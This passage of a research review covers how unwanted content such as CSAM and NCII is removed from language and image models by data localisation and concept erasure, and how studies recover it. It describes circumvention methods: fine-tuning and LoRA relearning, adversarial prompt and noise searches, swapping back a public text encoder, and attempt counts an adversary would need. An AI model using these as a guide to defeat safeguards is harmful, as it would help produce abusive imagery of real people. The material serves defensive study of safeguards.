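Filters depend on labels, and labels always contain some errors. Some recent methods are designed to avoid this problem by training on all the data while directing the unwanted knowledge into a part of the model that the developer can delete.

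In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on Wikipedia, with a small number of its weights reserved for biology. On articles labelled as biology, they updated only the reserved weights. On some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. They trained on the remaining text normally, and after training they set the reserved weights to zero.

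The method tolerates bad labels because the reserved weights gradually specialise. Once they handle most of the biology, an unlabelled passage about biology mostly changes them too. The researchers measured this in a separate experiment, where they trained a model on English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

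Fine-tuning the Wikipedia model back to a normal level of biology took 92 million tokens of biology text. A model trained with a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, needed the same amount, and a model treated with RMU needed 13 million. To undo the filtering, an attacker therefore had to supply about two-thirds as much biology text as the whole training set had contained (about 137 million tokens). This is closer to teaching the subject from scratch than anything in the image experiments, but the model had only 254 million parameters, and the method made training about 5% less efficient.

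Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put each restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, in its own detachable module. Removing the modules gave results close to those of data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and better results when the researchers withheld half of the labels. In that test, the model without its modules predicted restricted text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model after 85% of its training, because the filter had let all the unlabelled text through. The study's fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect a larger one to recover some of the knowledge.

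These methods require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues extended the idea to already trained language models with many "experts", only a few of which process any given word, in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026). They added new experts, moved hazardous knowledge into them by further training, and then deleted them. In one model, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 42.8%, while in a model treated with RMU it recovered from 44.1% to 78.3%.

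Jin and colleagues did the later fine-tuning while the extra experts were still attached, so those experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that came back. The researchers then deleted the experts. A developer can work in that order before release, but an outsider who downloads the finished model gets it without those experts. The study therefore doesn't show whether the finished model would resist tampering by an outsider.

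The four studies of knowledge removal published alongside or after *Deep Ignorance* all concern text. If localisation worked equally well in image models, it could help with pictures of children that detectors miss, since these are mislabelled pictures. But these methods at best imitate a perfect filter, and even a perfect filter would not stop a model from learning the content later. Stable Diffusion learned Sprigatito from 200 pictures, although its original training data contained none of it.

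### Why a picture may be easier to teach back

The image attack restored most of the ability with about the same relative effort as the text attack, which failed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 305 million tokens, about one part in 1,800 of the 550 billion in the original training. Creţu and colleagues spent 16 minutes, about the same share of their training time by the estimate given earlier. The comparison is crude because it sets tokens against minutes.

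As a partial explanation, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works against precise knowledge found in only a small share of documents, such as scientific facts, but fails against general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. In line with this, they found that a language model trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than one trained on unfiltered data.

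Neither category quite fits a visual concept, and the following explanation is conjecture. The appearance of a child is specific, but it is a single pattern, and a model that can draw adults has already learned most of it, including faces, skin, clothes, light and posture. A few pictures may be enough to teach the remaining differences. Virology consists of thousands of separate facts, and learning one reveals little about the others. If so, the 200 pictures of Sprigatito were enough because they all taught the same thing, whereas each of the roughly 24,000 documents in the biology attack taught something different.

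The supply of material also differs, and the evidence for this is firmer. O'Brien and colleagues report that the datasets and tests for their biology experiments cost over $200,000 to make, and they suspect that a lack of good data would limit an attacker more than a lack of computing power. Pictures of children, and of most people whom someone might target with NCII, are free and take no expertise to recognise.

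The two teams measured success differently, which set a lower standard for the image models and may explain some of the contrast. Creţu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if one picture in twelve was good enough, while O'Brien and colleagues measured average accuracy over hundreds of questions. A language model that answered correctly once in twelve tries would do badly on that test. Both measures are reasonable, since a person can see at a glance which picture worked but may not be able to tell which of twelve answers about virology is right.

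A fairer comparison would filter one narrow visual concept and one broad subject, such as the anatomy of hundreds of insect species, from the training data of the same large image model, then measure how much fine-tuning it took to restore each. If the insect anatomy took far longer, the breadth of the subject would explain why the two teams' results differed. If both returned within minutes, the cause would be something about image models themselves. Neither team ran this experiment, and until someone does, the success of *Deep Ignorance* gives little reason to expect that a filtered image model would resist fine-tuning for as long.

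## How can a concept be removed from a model that is already trained?

Concept erasure changes a trained model with the aim of stopping a kind of output, such as nudity, regardless of which training data led to it. Machine unlearning also changes a trained model, but aims to match the model that retraining without certain examples would have produced.

Gandikota and colleagues, who introduced the best-known erasure method, note that unlearning assumes someone can identify the training examples responsible for a concept. Nobody can list every picture that taught a model what a naked body looks like, so developers normally attempt erasure for a concept that broad.

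### Imitating a model that never saw the data

*Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal result of unlearning a set of training pictures as a model trained from scratch on the remaining ones. Concept erasure has no equivalent standard, because no particular training set corresponds to "the same model without nudity".

Retraining the model without the unwanted data is the standard, because data absent from training can't have influenced the weights. Developers seldom do this because it is expensive and one retraining is rarely enough. Bogen and colleagues note that thousands of people might ask a company to delete their data under European privacy law, and that the company might have to retrain many times even if it handled the requests in batches. Some methods organise training in advance so that a deletion requires repeating only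 part of it. Others adjust the finished weights and come with a proof that the result resembles a retrained model, but researchers developed nearly all of these for models that sort things into categories, not for generators.

The remaining option is fine-tuning. The simplest version continues training on everything except A, in the hope that the model forgets A. A harsher version trains on A with the sign of the loss reversed, so that the model gets worse at those pictures. Alberti and colleagues tried both on a model trained on 30,000 celebrity photographs, aiming to remove six faces in separate runs. They added noise to a face, had the model restore it, and measured how similar the result was to the original. The similarity was 0.87 before unlearning and still 0.87 after continued training. Reversing the loss reduced it to 0.02 but ruined the model. Its Fréchet inception distance (FID),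 which measures how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, rose from 30 to 334.

Their own method combines the two. Let L(X) and L(A) be the model's average losses on all the pictures and on the ones to forget. The new loss is

L = n/(n − k) · L(X) − (1 + s) · k/(n − k) · L(A)

With s = 0, this is the loss for continued training without A, written as the loss on all the data minus the part from A. A positive s gives the subtracted part more weight, which pushes the model to forget A. This reduced the similarity to 0.36 without harming image quality. On Stable Diffusion, the method stopped the model from reproducing memorised training pictures for nearly 90% of the prompts tested. A later method, *ReTrack* (2025), redirects the model from a forgotten picture towards that picture's nearest neighbours.

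Even perfect unlearning would do little to prevent prohibited content, though. Alberti and colleagues allow the repaired model to generate something like A if it could have generalised to it from the remaining data. A model that had unlearned every piece of CSAM in its training set could therefore still produce CSAM by combining other concepts it has learned. This is why Bogen and colleagues say that removing such material may be necessary but is not sufficient. To prevent that output, a developer has to erase a concept, and for both CSAM and NCII the obvious choice is sexual content.

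### Training a model against its own guidance

Gandikota and colleagues published Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, in 2023. It reverses the guidance formula described earlier, which exaggerates the difference that a prompt makes, and trains the reversal into the weights. For a concept named c, the fine-tuned model learns to predict

ε_target = ε̂*(zₜ, t) − η · [ε̂*(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂*(zₜ, t)]

The star marks a frozen copy of the original model. The first term is the noise that this copy predicts without a prompt, and the bracket is the change that the concept's name makes to that prediction. When Gandikota and colleagues amplified this change and turned it into a picture, the style or object was recognisable. The number η sets how far to move the prediction in the opposite direction. At η = 0, the model would only ignore the name.

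In the earlier example, the network predicted 0.2 for one number without the prompt and 0.5 with it. With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If the unprompted prediction stays at 0.2, prompting for the concept with a guidance strength of 3 now gives 0.2 + 3 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −0.7, compared with 1.1 from the original model. The guidance that used to strengthen the concept now pushes the picture away from it.

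The formula comes from a statement about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues wanted a model that generates each picture x with probability

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

where P(c | x) is the probability that the picture shows the concept. The more clearly a picture shows it, the rarer that picture becomes. Bayes' rule turns this into an expression in terms of the original model's prompted and unprompted distributions, and a standard result connects the gradients of their logarithms to noise predictions, which gives the target above.

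Training repeats four steps:

1. The model being edited partly draws a picture for the concept's name.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that picture twice, with the name and without it.
3. The software combines the two predictions into the target.
4. It adjusts the edited model's weights so that its own prediction for the name moves closer to the target.

The developer needs no pictures, only the name, since the original model supplies all the knowledge of what to avoid.

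ESD has two versions, which change different weights. In models of that generation, the prompt enters the denoising network through "cross-attention" layers, which link words to regions of the picture. ESD-x changes only those layers. It is suited to removing an artist's style, because it takes effect mainly when the prompt contains the artist's name. ESD-u changes the rest of the denoising network, so it affects a concept even if the prompt doesn't mention it. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity, which a model may add unprompted. But when they used it to remove Van Gogh's style, it also changed the styles of other painters.

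A detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the images that the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from 4,703 test prompts, many of which never mention nudity. After ESD-u, the number fell to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417, so erasure did better than the filter at a tiny fraction of the cost. By the formula for Q, someone drawing from these prompts at random would need 104 tries after ESD-u, instead of 17 with the unmodified model, for a 95% chance of at least one such image. At five seconds an image, that would take less than nine minutes.

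Stronger erasure removes more of a concept but does more damage to other subjects. With the erasure strength η set to 1, ESD-u removed 83% of the nudity, and a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7%. With η = 10, it removed 92%, and accuracy fell by 34%. Erasing whole objects also affected other subjects. In ten tests that each erased one object, the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased object and to 63.2% for the other nine. Erasing the French horn removed it almost completely but reduced accuracy on the other objects by a third. Erasing churches mostly failed, because the model learned to leave off the crosses but still drew the buildings.

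### Rewriting what a word brings up

Fine-tuning needs many small updates to a model's weights. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) instead presents a method, UCE, that calculates new cross-attention weights directly and takes less than a minute.

A cross-attention layer holds two tables of weights that act on each word's embedding c, the list of numbers that the text encoder produces for it. One table turns c into a "key", which determines where in the picture the word has an effect. The other turns it into a "value", which determines what the word contributes there. UCE replaces each old table W_old with a new table W that minimises

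Σ ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the concepts to erase. Each vᵢ* is the output that the old table gave for a substitute, such as "art" for a named artist, or an empty prompt for nudity. The second sum covers concepts that the developer wants to keep, and penalises any change in their outputs. Because both sums are squares of linear expressions, the minimum has an exact formula:

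W = (Σ vᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ) (Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The formula also explains why erasing a concept damages related ones. If the embeddings to erase and to keep point in unrelated directions, a single W can satisfy both sums. At the other extreme, if an erased word and a protected word have the same embedding, the best W gives an output halfway between the old one and the substitute, which only partly erases the first concept and also damages the second. Similar concepts come closest to this extreme because they tend to have similar embeddings.

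UCE changes only the two tables. After the edit, the word "nudity" maps to something else, but the layers that draw the image are unchanged.

### Looking for the weights that matter

Several methods try to reduce the damage by changing fewer weights. SalUn ("saliency unlearning") identifies the weights most closely associated with the concept and fine-tunes only those. ConceptPrune finds individual neurons in the denoising network's feed-forward layers that respond to the concept and removes them, without any training.

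Individual neurons are poor targets because one neuron often helps draw several unrelated things. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested ConceptPrune on SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.4. ConceptPrune removed nudity from every test image, but its pictures differed from the original model's about four times as much as ESD's did, measured by FID.

Xiahou and colleagues instead use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Each feature tends to correspond to something more specific than a neuron does. Their method, ConceptACP, works in three stages:

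- It runs prompts with and without the concept, and scores every feature in four cross-attention blocks by how much more active it is when the concept is present. It then picks the block that contains the highest-scoring feature.
- It multiplies the relevant features by a negative number and converts the result back into the block's normal output.
- It trains that one block to produce the corrected outputs by itself, while keeping its outputs for other prompts unchanged.

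The developer can then discard the autoencoder. An earlier method, SAeUron, leaves it attached while the model runs. This made generation 73% slower in the same tests, and anyone with the weights can detach the autoencoder.

On SDXL, ConceptACP removed the target from an average of 89% of images across four concepts (nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes), compared with 78% for ConceptPrune, 45% for UCE and 42% for ESD. On SDXL-Turbo, which generates an image in one to four steps, ESD had no measurable effect on nudity when the model used one step. Xiahou and colleagues attribute this mainly to ESD spreading its corrections over dozens of denoising steps. Their own method, ConceptACP, sometimes removed the whole person along with the nudity, because it suppresses features without specifying what should replace them.

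The scores can be misleading. They come from a classifier that checks each picture for the concept, and it detected no Van Gogh style in 58% of the one-step pictures from the unedited SDXL-Turbo. In the four-step setting, ESD scored 83% for removing parachutes, but Xiahou and colleagues found that its pictures were dense, abstract and cartoonish.

Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, apply a similar idea to the model's text input. Many recent generators pass the text encoder's output through a single narrow layer before generating the image. The researchers train a sparse replacement for that layer, switch off the features that carry the unwanted concept, and permanently install the replacement. Training takes little compute because it doesn't require running the large generator. On FLUX.1, a model with 12 billion parameters, the method's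 success rate at removing styles was up to 21 percentage points higher than that of competing methods. Kumar and colleagues call the removal persistent even when users have the weights, since there is no add-on to detach. This is a weaker property than surviving fine-tuning. Their main tests covered styles and objects, not nudity.

### Erasing the detours as well

After an edit tied to the word "nudity", other wordings may still produce the concept. Adversarially trained methods search for such wordings during erasure. AdvUnlearn, Receler and STEREO each alternate between looking for a prompt or embedding that brings the concept back and training the model not to respond to it. RECE does something similar with closed-form edits. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) describes it as deriving an embedding that still evokes the concept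 after the first edit, then editing again.

In an open release, the most effective weights to change may also be easy for users to replace. According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), AdvUnlearn resists hostile prompts best when it changes the text encoder and leaves the denoising network alone. The text encoder is a separate part, and Stable Diffusion's original encoder is public, so a user could put it back.

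*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from pictures instead of words. It uses an editing model to remove the concept from images that show it, for example by adding clothes to a nude figure while leaving the pose and background alone. It then adds noise to each original image and calculates what that noise would have to be if the edited version were underneath. The generative model learns to predict the calculated noise both with and without a prompt, so that it moves toward the edited version in either case. The method changes all the attention layers in the denoising network for styles and celebrities, and the most relevant tenth of the weights outside cross-attention for nudity.

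### What erasure achieves under ordinary prompts

Current methods can almost always stop an older model from producing a single well-known concept in response to simple requests. Xiang and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for pictures in Van Gogh's style, and a classifier recognised the style in 76% of them. ESD reduced this to 2%, and AdvUnlearn, STEREO and VisualErase each reduced it to zero. The FID on unrelated captions was 14.0 for the original model, 14.1 for AdvUnlearn, 14.7 for VisualErase and 15.8 for STEREO, so a user requesting other images would probably notice little difference.

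Such tests mostly use the concept's own name. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five methods on 206 concepts, including objects, celebrities, styles, logos and kinds of unsafe content. It also used prompts that described each concept without naming it. A model that no longer drew a dog on request might still draw one when the prompt described a loyal companion with a wagging tail. Most methods did noticeably worse on such descriptions. Ordinary users can write them without hostile intent or technical skill, so developers should expect this to happen. The next section discusses the separate question of whether the concept survives inside the model.

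Wei and colleagues also found problems that FID, a general score of image quality, does not measure. Most of the erased models matched or beat the original's FID, but they drew concepts similar to the erased one less reliably than unrelated concepts. When a prompt didn't specify a person's sex or ethnicity, the erased models depicted men and white people more often than the original did, to varying degrees. Generation also took two to eight times as long, which is odd because these methods only alter existing weights, and Xiahou and colleagues count such methods as adding nothing to the running time.

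### Many concepts at once

A developer might want to erase hundreds of celebrities, so that nobody can generate nude pictures of them by name. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues tested erasure at this scale with UCE, using a list of 1,000 artists. They erased between one and all 1,000 while protecting the rest. Erasing 100 artists raised the model's FID (lower is better) only slightly, from 14.5 to 15.1. Erasing 500 raised it to 72.4, and the pictures no longer matched their prompts well.

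Later methods are faster and cover more concepts. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on a single processor with little harm to other subjects. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes EMCID, a method that makes more than 1,000 edits at once.

Faster erasure doesn't protect what the erased concepts have in common. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as more celebrities are erased from Stable Diffusion, it gets worse at drawing people at all, because each erasure also suppresses some of what faces have in common. Tu and colleagues group related concepts under a parent, such as "person" or "bird", and erase each group with one LoRA add-on, which contains two thin tables. They fix the table applied to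 the layer's input so that it filters out the directions that represent the parent, and train only the other. The add-on can then respond to what distinguishes one celebrity from another, but hardly at all to what they share.

Xiahou and colleagues saw a similar conflict on a smaller scale. Erasing nudity and Van Gogh's style together worked as well as erasing each alone, because ConceptACP had placed them in different blocks. Image quality suffered, however. Churches and parachutes shared a block, and when the researchers erased both, the success rate for churches fell from 80% to 64%.

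Erasing names can protect only people the model can already depict. An abuser can add anyone else by personalisation, so the relevant defence for those people is erasing sexual content.

### Newer image models

Most of these methods were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Many newer generators use transformers (the architecture behind language models) and a training method called flow matching. With flow matching, the network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy latent should move to become a picture, rather than the noise in the picture.

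*EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) explains why the older methods transfer badly to FLUX.1. The model has no separate cross-attention layers for ESD-x or UCE to edit, because words and image patches pass through the same attention layers. Its text encoder, T5, also represents whole sentences better than single words. The researchers found that the nearest neighbours of "nude" in T5's vocabulary were "lean", "deer" and "girl". A method that uses such distances to decide which concepts to erase and which to protect will therefore choose badly.

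EraseAnything++ keeps the ESD target but replaces each noise prediction with a velocity. It also penalizes attention to the unwanted word, and a language model chooses unrelated concepts to protect. Erasing one concept and protecting the others often conflict, so the method limits how much each training step may harm the protected concepts. If a step would exceed the limit, the method gives more weight to protecting them. It trains only a LoRA, equal to less than 0.01% of the model's parameters, on the layers that bring text into the shared attention.

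Fan and colleagues ran the 4,703 prompts that Gandikota and colleagues used through FLUX.1 and counted the body parts that a nudity detector found. Their total includes armpits, bellies and feet, so the middle column below counts only female breasts, genitals and buttocks.

| Method | All detections | Breasts (female), genitals, buttocks | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified FLUX.1 | 605 | 200 | 21.3 |
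| ESD-x | 506 | 175 | 23.1 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 87 | 22.5 |
| SalUn | 208 | 49 | 22.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 203 | 60 | 22.4 |
| UCE | 173 | 50 | 30.7 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 40 | 21.7 |

ESD-u, which had removed 83% of the nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, removed about half of the detections here. UCE leaves the fewest detections in total but greatly reduces quality, and EraseAnything++ does better on the body parts that matter most. Fan and colleagues designed their method for this architecture and had to adapt most of the others to it, so the comparison favours theirs. Even so, the best result leaves a fifth of the more explicit detections.

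### Video

Video models use attention across time to keep frames consistent, and Fan and colleagues found that this can reintroduce an erased concept in later frames, even if it was absent at the start of the video. They therefore erase the concept from the opening frame first, then extend the same training to the layers that connect the frames.

EraseAnything++ tested its method on Open-Sora 2.0, an open video model, with detailed prompts that described nudity. The detector flagged 58.6% of frames from the original model and 17.3% after erasure. Two earlier methods for video, T2VUnlearning and VideoEraser, came close, at 19.7% and 21.5%, but did more damage to the videos. T2VUnlearning sometimes deleted the person instead of the nudity. VideoEraser reduced nudity largely by stopping movement. Only 19% of its videos showed real movement, compared with 58% for the original model and 56% for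 EraseAnything++. VideoEraser scored best on a common measure of smooth motion because almost nothing in its videos moved.

Fan and colleagues also examined videos whose first tenth contained no nudity. Nudity appeared later in 7.2% of these videos with EraseAnything++, and in 23.6% when they left out the training across frames. A developer who checked only the opening frames would miss these cases. The 17.3% is a share of frames, so it doesn't measure how many videos contain at least one explicit frame, which is what matters to a person depicted in them.

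### A released model family

Erasure can limit an open-weight model only if the developer applies it before release. The German company Black Forest Labs did this with FLUX.2, a family of models that generate and edit images. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (February 2026) describes the process and the results.

The company first filtered known CSAM and several categories of nude and pornographic material out of the training data. It then ran several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress the model's remaining ability to produce NCII and CSAM. The fine-tuning covered both written prompts and requests to alter an uploaded photograph, whereas the erasure experiments described above all started from text.

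An outside firm, Cinder, tested five FLUX.2 models before release, along with several competitors' open-weight models. It used about 3,800 prompts, some asking for prohibited content outright and others disguising the request, and human reviewers classified the results. The targeted fine-tuning reduced successful attacks by 77 to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints (versions saved during development). The released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as the other popular open-weight models tested. The smallest FLUX.2 models, which their developer expects people to run most widely on their own computers, had the fewest vulnerabilities.

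These results are good, and the test covered editing as well as prompting on models that people actually use. But Black Forest Labs commissioned the test, chose what to publish and had a commercial interest in the outcome. It also reports failure rates only relative to other models or earlier versions, so readers cannot calculate Q from them. If an early checkpoint had failed on one prompt in ten, an adversary would need about 130 tries for a 95% chance of success after a 77% reduction, and about 1,500 after a 98% reduction. Someone running the model at home could make either number of attempts in an afternoon.

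The company had filtered the data before it trained the earlier checkpoints, so any ability that the later fine-tuning removed had remained despite the filtering.

Cinder tested the models as released and didn't fine-tune them to bring the content back. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning or LoRA add-ons. The company expects the safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power an attacker would need, but hasn't published a measurement of the increase.

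## Is a removed concept gone or only harder to reach?

If a model is prompted for an erased concept and draws something else, it may have lost the concept, or it may still be able to draw it, just not when prompted for it directly. The substitute picture doesn't show which is true. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a diffusion model also draws a coherent picture when the prompt is a string of random letters.

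### Steering away or damage

Lu and colleagues describe two ways in which erasure might work. In "guidance-based avoidance", the edit changes how a prompt steers the image at each denoising step, so that the word "church" no longer steers it towards churches. This makes the model unwilling, in the sense used earlier, because the weights that draw churches may survive and some other input may still reach them. "Destruction-based removal" brings the model closer to incapable, because the prompt steers the image as before but the model has become bad at drawing churches and draws the nearest thing it still can.

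The two accounts predict different substitutes for the removed concept. A damaged model should keep producing the same neighbouring concept, while a steered one should produce a wide mixture, much as if it had no prompt. Lu and colleagues saw this pattern when they gradually increased the strength of erasure. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training loss, often led to one consistent replacement, while ESD led to varied ones. They acknowledge that a consistent substitute can be misleading evidence of damage, because a steered model may also settle on one.

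Their other probes tried to bring the concept back without changing the weights. They erased ten kinds of object and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. One probe used software to search for an input that would make the erased model draw the concept. In another, the original model did the first fifth of the denoising and the erased model finished the picture. A third added randomness while the picture formed. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column instead shows how often it recognised concepts that should have survived. "Task vectors" means fine-tuning a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moving the original weights in the opposite direction.

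| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched-for input | Unfinished picture | Extra randomness | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

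All seven erasure methods appear to work under ordinary prompts. The probes distinguish UCE, ESD and RECE, which mostly steer the model away from the removed concept, from gradient ascent, which mostly damages the model's knowledge of it. That damage extends to other concepts, since the methods that left the least for the probes to recover also did worst on everything else.

Lu and colleagues say that the division isn't absolute, and STEREO is an example. It resisted the searches well, yet it completed about a fifth of the unfinished pictures as the erased concept. In some cases, extra randomness brought back a church that the searches had failed to find. A single probe that recovers nothing is therefore weak evidence that the concept is gone.

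Recovering a concept also does not necessarily prove that the knowledge survived. The most successful search adapts a personalisation technique designed to make a model draw subjects it didn't know. Another probe starts from an unfinished picture, and an unfinished picture of a church already contains the church's outline. Both probes give the model some of the information being tested for, and all seven models had once learned the concept, so there was no comparison with a model that had never seen it. Extra randomness supplies no such information, so its results of 22 to 31% for UCE and ESD are better evidence. But that probe kept the best of many attempts at each prompt, so some of those successes may be luck.

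### Attacks with words and without them

*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks that change a prompt's wording with attacks that don't. The tests covered nine erasure methods and six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish). Three attacks on the wording brought the concept back in 7%, 11% and 52% of cases on average. An attack through an accompanying image succeeded 71% of the time, and one through the random noise the picture starts from succeeded 70% of the time.

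Training a model against hostile prompts helped, but less so against attacks that didn't use text. The strongest attack that reworded prompts recovered concepts from models trained with AdvUnlearn and STEREO about 25% of the time, while the two text-free attacks recovered them 50 to 62% of the time. Testing only with reworded prompts would have made these models look much safer than they were.

The 70% should be discounted somewhat. Li and colleagues counted the noise attack as successful if the concept appeared in any of 30 candidate pictures. Even without an attack, a model that still showed the concept in one picture out of ten would show it at least once in 30 independent tries 96% of the time. The attack also started from noise derived from a real picture of the concept. When Li and colleagues used random noise instead, the attack's success rate against ESD fell from 95% to 61%, so part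 of the recovered content had come from the reference picture.

This discounting matters for the narrower question of what is left in the weights, but it doesn't help the developer much, since a real adversary may also try 30 times and have a reference picture.

### Looking inside

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, investigated whether a removed concept is gone or only harder to reach by intervening on a model's internal activity. They compared how the original model responds to matched prompts, such as a scene with a cat and the same scene with a dog. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a layer's activity into separate features, to identify the features whose response to the concept had weakened after erasure. They then added the original response back while the erased model was generating an image, without changing the prompt or the weights.

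Researchers tested 67 combinations of erasure method and concept on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and counted a concept as recovered if their intervention beat a random one by at least 20 percentage points. By that standard, the concept came back in 40 combinations. These included 26 of the 28 involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving styles, characters or logos.

These figures are generous because they count a combination if either of two rules for choosing layers worked, and because the researchers settled parts of the procedure after seeing results from the same test scenes. Separately, the two rules gave 22 and 37. A new test on cats erased with UCE, with everything fixed in advance, produced 7 detections in 48 pictures (15%), compared with none for the random intervention. The rate in the first test was 76%. Detectors also counted fragments, such as cat fur without a cat,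 although human raters accepted 10 of 20 pictures from one sample as a proper cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for the control. A small trial on the newer FLUX.1 gave 11 detections in 48 pictures, compared with 8 for the control, which is hardly a difference.

Shi and colleagues interpret recoveries cautiously, because the added signal comes from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The most natural reading is that much of the mechanism for drawing a cat still works and that erasure weakened the signal that activates it. That fits the steering account, but the experiment can't show how much knowledge of cats the edited weights hold by themselves. *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, a 2026 study of machine unlearning, similarly attributes many apparent successes to a mismatch between the features a model computes and the final layer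 that turns them into outputs.

An edit can also reveal which concepts the developer erased. The method in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires the altered weights, the public weights from which the developer started, and a long list of ordinary words. It compares the two sets of weights to determine which concepts were erased and how many, within seconds and without generating a picture. It works on image and video models and doesn't require knowing which erasure method the developer used.

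This doesn't show that the concept is still there, and it gives little help to someone who only wants the content, since that person already has the original model. Deng and colleagues are concerned about privacy. If a developer erases a few private individuals at their request, comparing the two models reveals who they were, which the original model alone doesn't. Outsiders can't make that comparison if the developer erases before the first release, as Black Forest Labs did, and never publishes the earlier weights.

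### Teaching the concept back

Anyone who has the weights can train the model further as well as search for inputs. Li and colleagues took six models from which they had erased Van Gogh's style and trained a LoRA add-on for each, using pictures in that style. They then measured the share of images in which a classifier did not detect Van Gogh's style, so a higher figure means better erasure.

CeFlune, the paper's own method, started at 99% and fell to 6.5% after 50 training steps and 0% after 100. AdvUnlearn fell from 92% to 72.5%. The other four methods (ESD, UCE, ConceptPrune and SPM) ended between 1.5% and 18.5%, though UCE and SPM had initially removed the style from only about half of the images.

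CeFlune had been the most resistant of the nine methods to attacks through inputs, with the five attacks succeeding against it 24% of the time on average. It lost all of that resistance within 100 training steps. Resistance to input attacks is evidently a poor guide to resistance to training, so a developer releasing weights cannot safely infer one from the other.

AdvUnlearn may have done better simply because the training never touched the part of the model that held its safeguard. Li and colleagues attached their add-ons to the denoising network, but they may have used the version of AdvUnlearn that edits the text encoder.

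Fast relearning doesn't establish that the style had been in the weights all along. Stable Diffusion learned Sprigatito, the cartoon cat it had never seen, from 200 pictures, so a model that had truly lost Van Gogh's style might relearn it just as fast from examples. The experiment measures how hard it is to get the concept back, which is what matters for security, but it doesn't show whether the concept stayed in the weights after removal.

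A cleaner test is to train the model further on data that excludes the removed concept. *From Dormant to Deleted*, a 2025 study of image classifiers, does this and includes a control that the image-generation experiments lack: a classifier retrained from scratch without the examples to be forgotten. After unlearning, the classifiers got about 50% of the forgotten examples right. Further training on only the remaining data raised this to nearly 100% for a wide range of unlearning methods. The retrained classifier stayed at 50% after the same training, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept something from the forgotten examples.

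### Return without being taught

Generators show the same effect, which Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) called "concept resurgence" in *Unstable Unlearning*. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the resulting models on harmless pictures of the same general kind. In one task they erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on randomly chosen pictures of other celebrities.

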